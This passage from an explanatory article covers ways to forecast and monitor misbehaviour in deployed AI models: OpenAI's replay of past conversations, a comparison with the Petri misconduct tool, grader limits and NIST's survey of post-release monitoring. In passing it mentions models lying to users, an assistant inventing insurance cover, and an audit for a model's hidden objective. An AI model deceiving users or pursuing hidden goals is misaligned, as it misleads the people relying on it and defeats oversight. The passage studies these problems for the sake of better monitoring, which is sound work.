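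Unlike private logs, public logs let anyone compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether they agree because ordinary chats reveal a tendency to serious misconduct or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

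The insurer has less access than OpenAI but more than these outsiders. It can replay its own customers' messages on any model it can rent, including a rival provider's. It can't test a model before the provider offers access, but it can test one before switching its customers over. Its 1,000 messages with recorded answers from claims handlers are well suited to this, because the insurer can use those answers to check whether the new replies are right.

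### Problems with the evidence

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, chose the behaviours and supplied the grader. It also holds the data an outsider would need to repeat the work. However, the team registered its tests in advance and published both the failure of its main prediction and a correction that made its results look worse.

A subtler problem is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses half the lies in both replayed and real conversations, the forecast can match the outcome exactly even though both are half the true rate. The study therefore shows how well replay predicts the grader's labels. OpenAI had validated its graders in earlier work, but grader errors still affect estimates of how often users encounter a lie.

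Replays can miss rare disasters entirely. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimates for the oversampling. That won't help if a new feature introduces a failure that no old message would trigger. For these reasons, OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to make the model fail.

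Williams and colleagues do not report whether OpenAI kept the sampled conversations out of its training data. OpenAI was allowed to train on them, since the sample came only from users whose settings permitted it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists information that users provide among the model's training data. This does not show that GPT-5.4 had trained on any of the sampled conversations. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December and January, which left only a few weeks to train on them before GPT-5.4's release in March.

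If OpenAI had corrected the bad replies in those conversations and trained GPT-5.4 on the corrections, the model would probably behave better on the old openings than on new messages, and the forecasts would be too low. The forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours and too high for 7, but chance or the faulty environment could easily explain this imbalance.

Separating the two kinds of error provides a better check. GPT-5.4 can't have trained on conversations that took place after its release, so a large effect from training would have shown up as a difference between replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and replaying GPT-5.4's own. The difference was at most about 2.5-fold, and part of it presumably came from real changes in what users asked. The effects of training and of those changes could also have offset each other. OpenAI could settle this by setting aside a random share of conversations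 before training and comparing replays of those with replays of the rest.

### The state of monitoring after release

Checking a forecast requires a reliable measurement of what happened afterwards, and methods for that are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for NIST, which issued the report in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

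Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance with the law, and large-scale effects on society. Replay mainly addresses the first. It can't show whether the insurer's assistant will slow down during a storm, or whether customers will understand its answers. How people interact with AI systems took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

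Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know what to do after monitoring revealed an anomaly. Companies also have trouble finding enough people to review a fast-growing number of conversations, and competition discourages them from spending time on review. NIST lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks among the open questions. The report collects experts' opinions, so it can't show how common or serious each of these problems is.

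Developers often don't know how other companies use their models, and those companies can't see the training data. Logs may contain personal details that a company can't legally share. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the data failed.

Workshop participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. If the insurer found that its assistant was inventing flood cover, it could tell the provider, but other insurers that rent the same model might each have to learn of the fault from their own customers.
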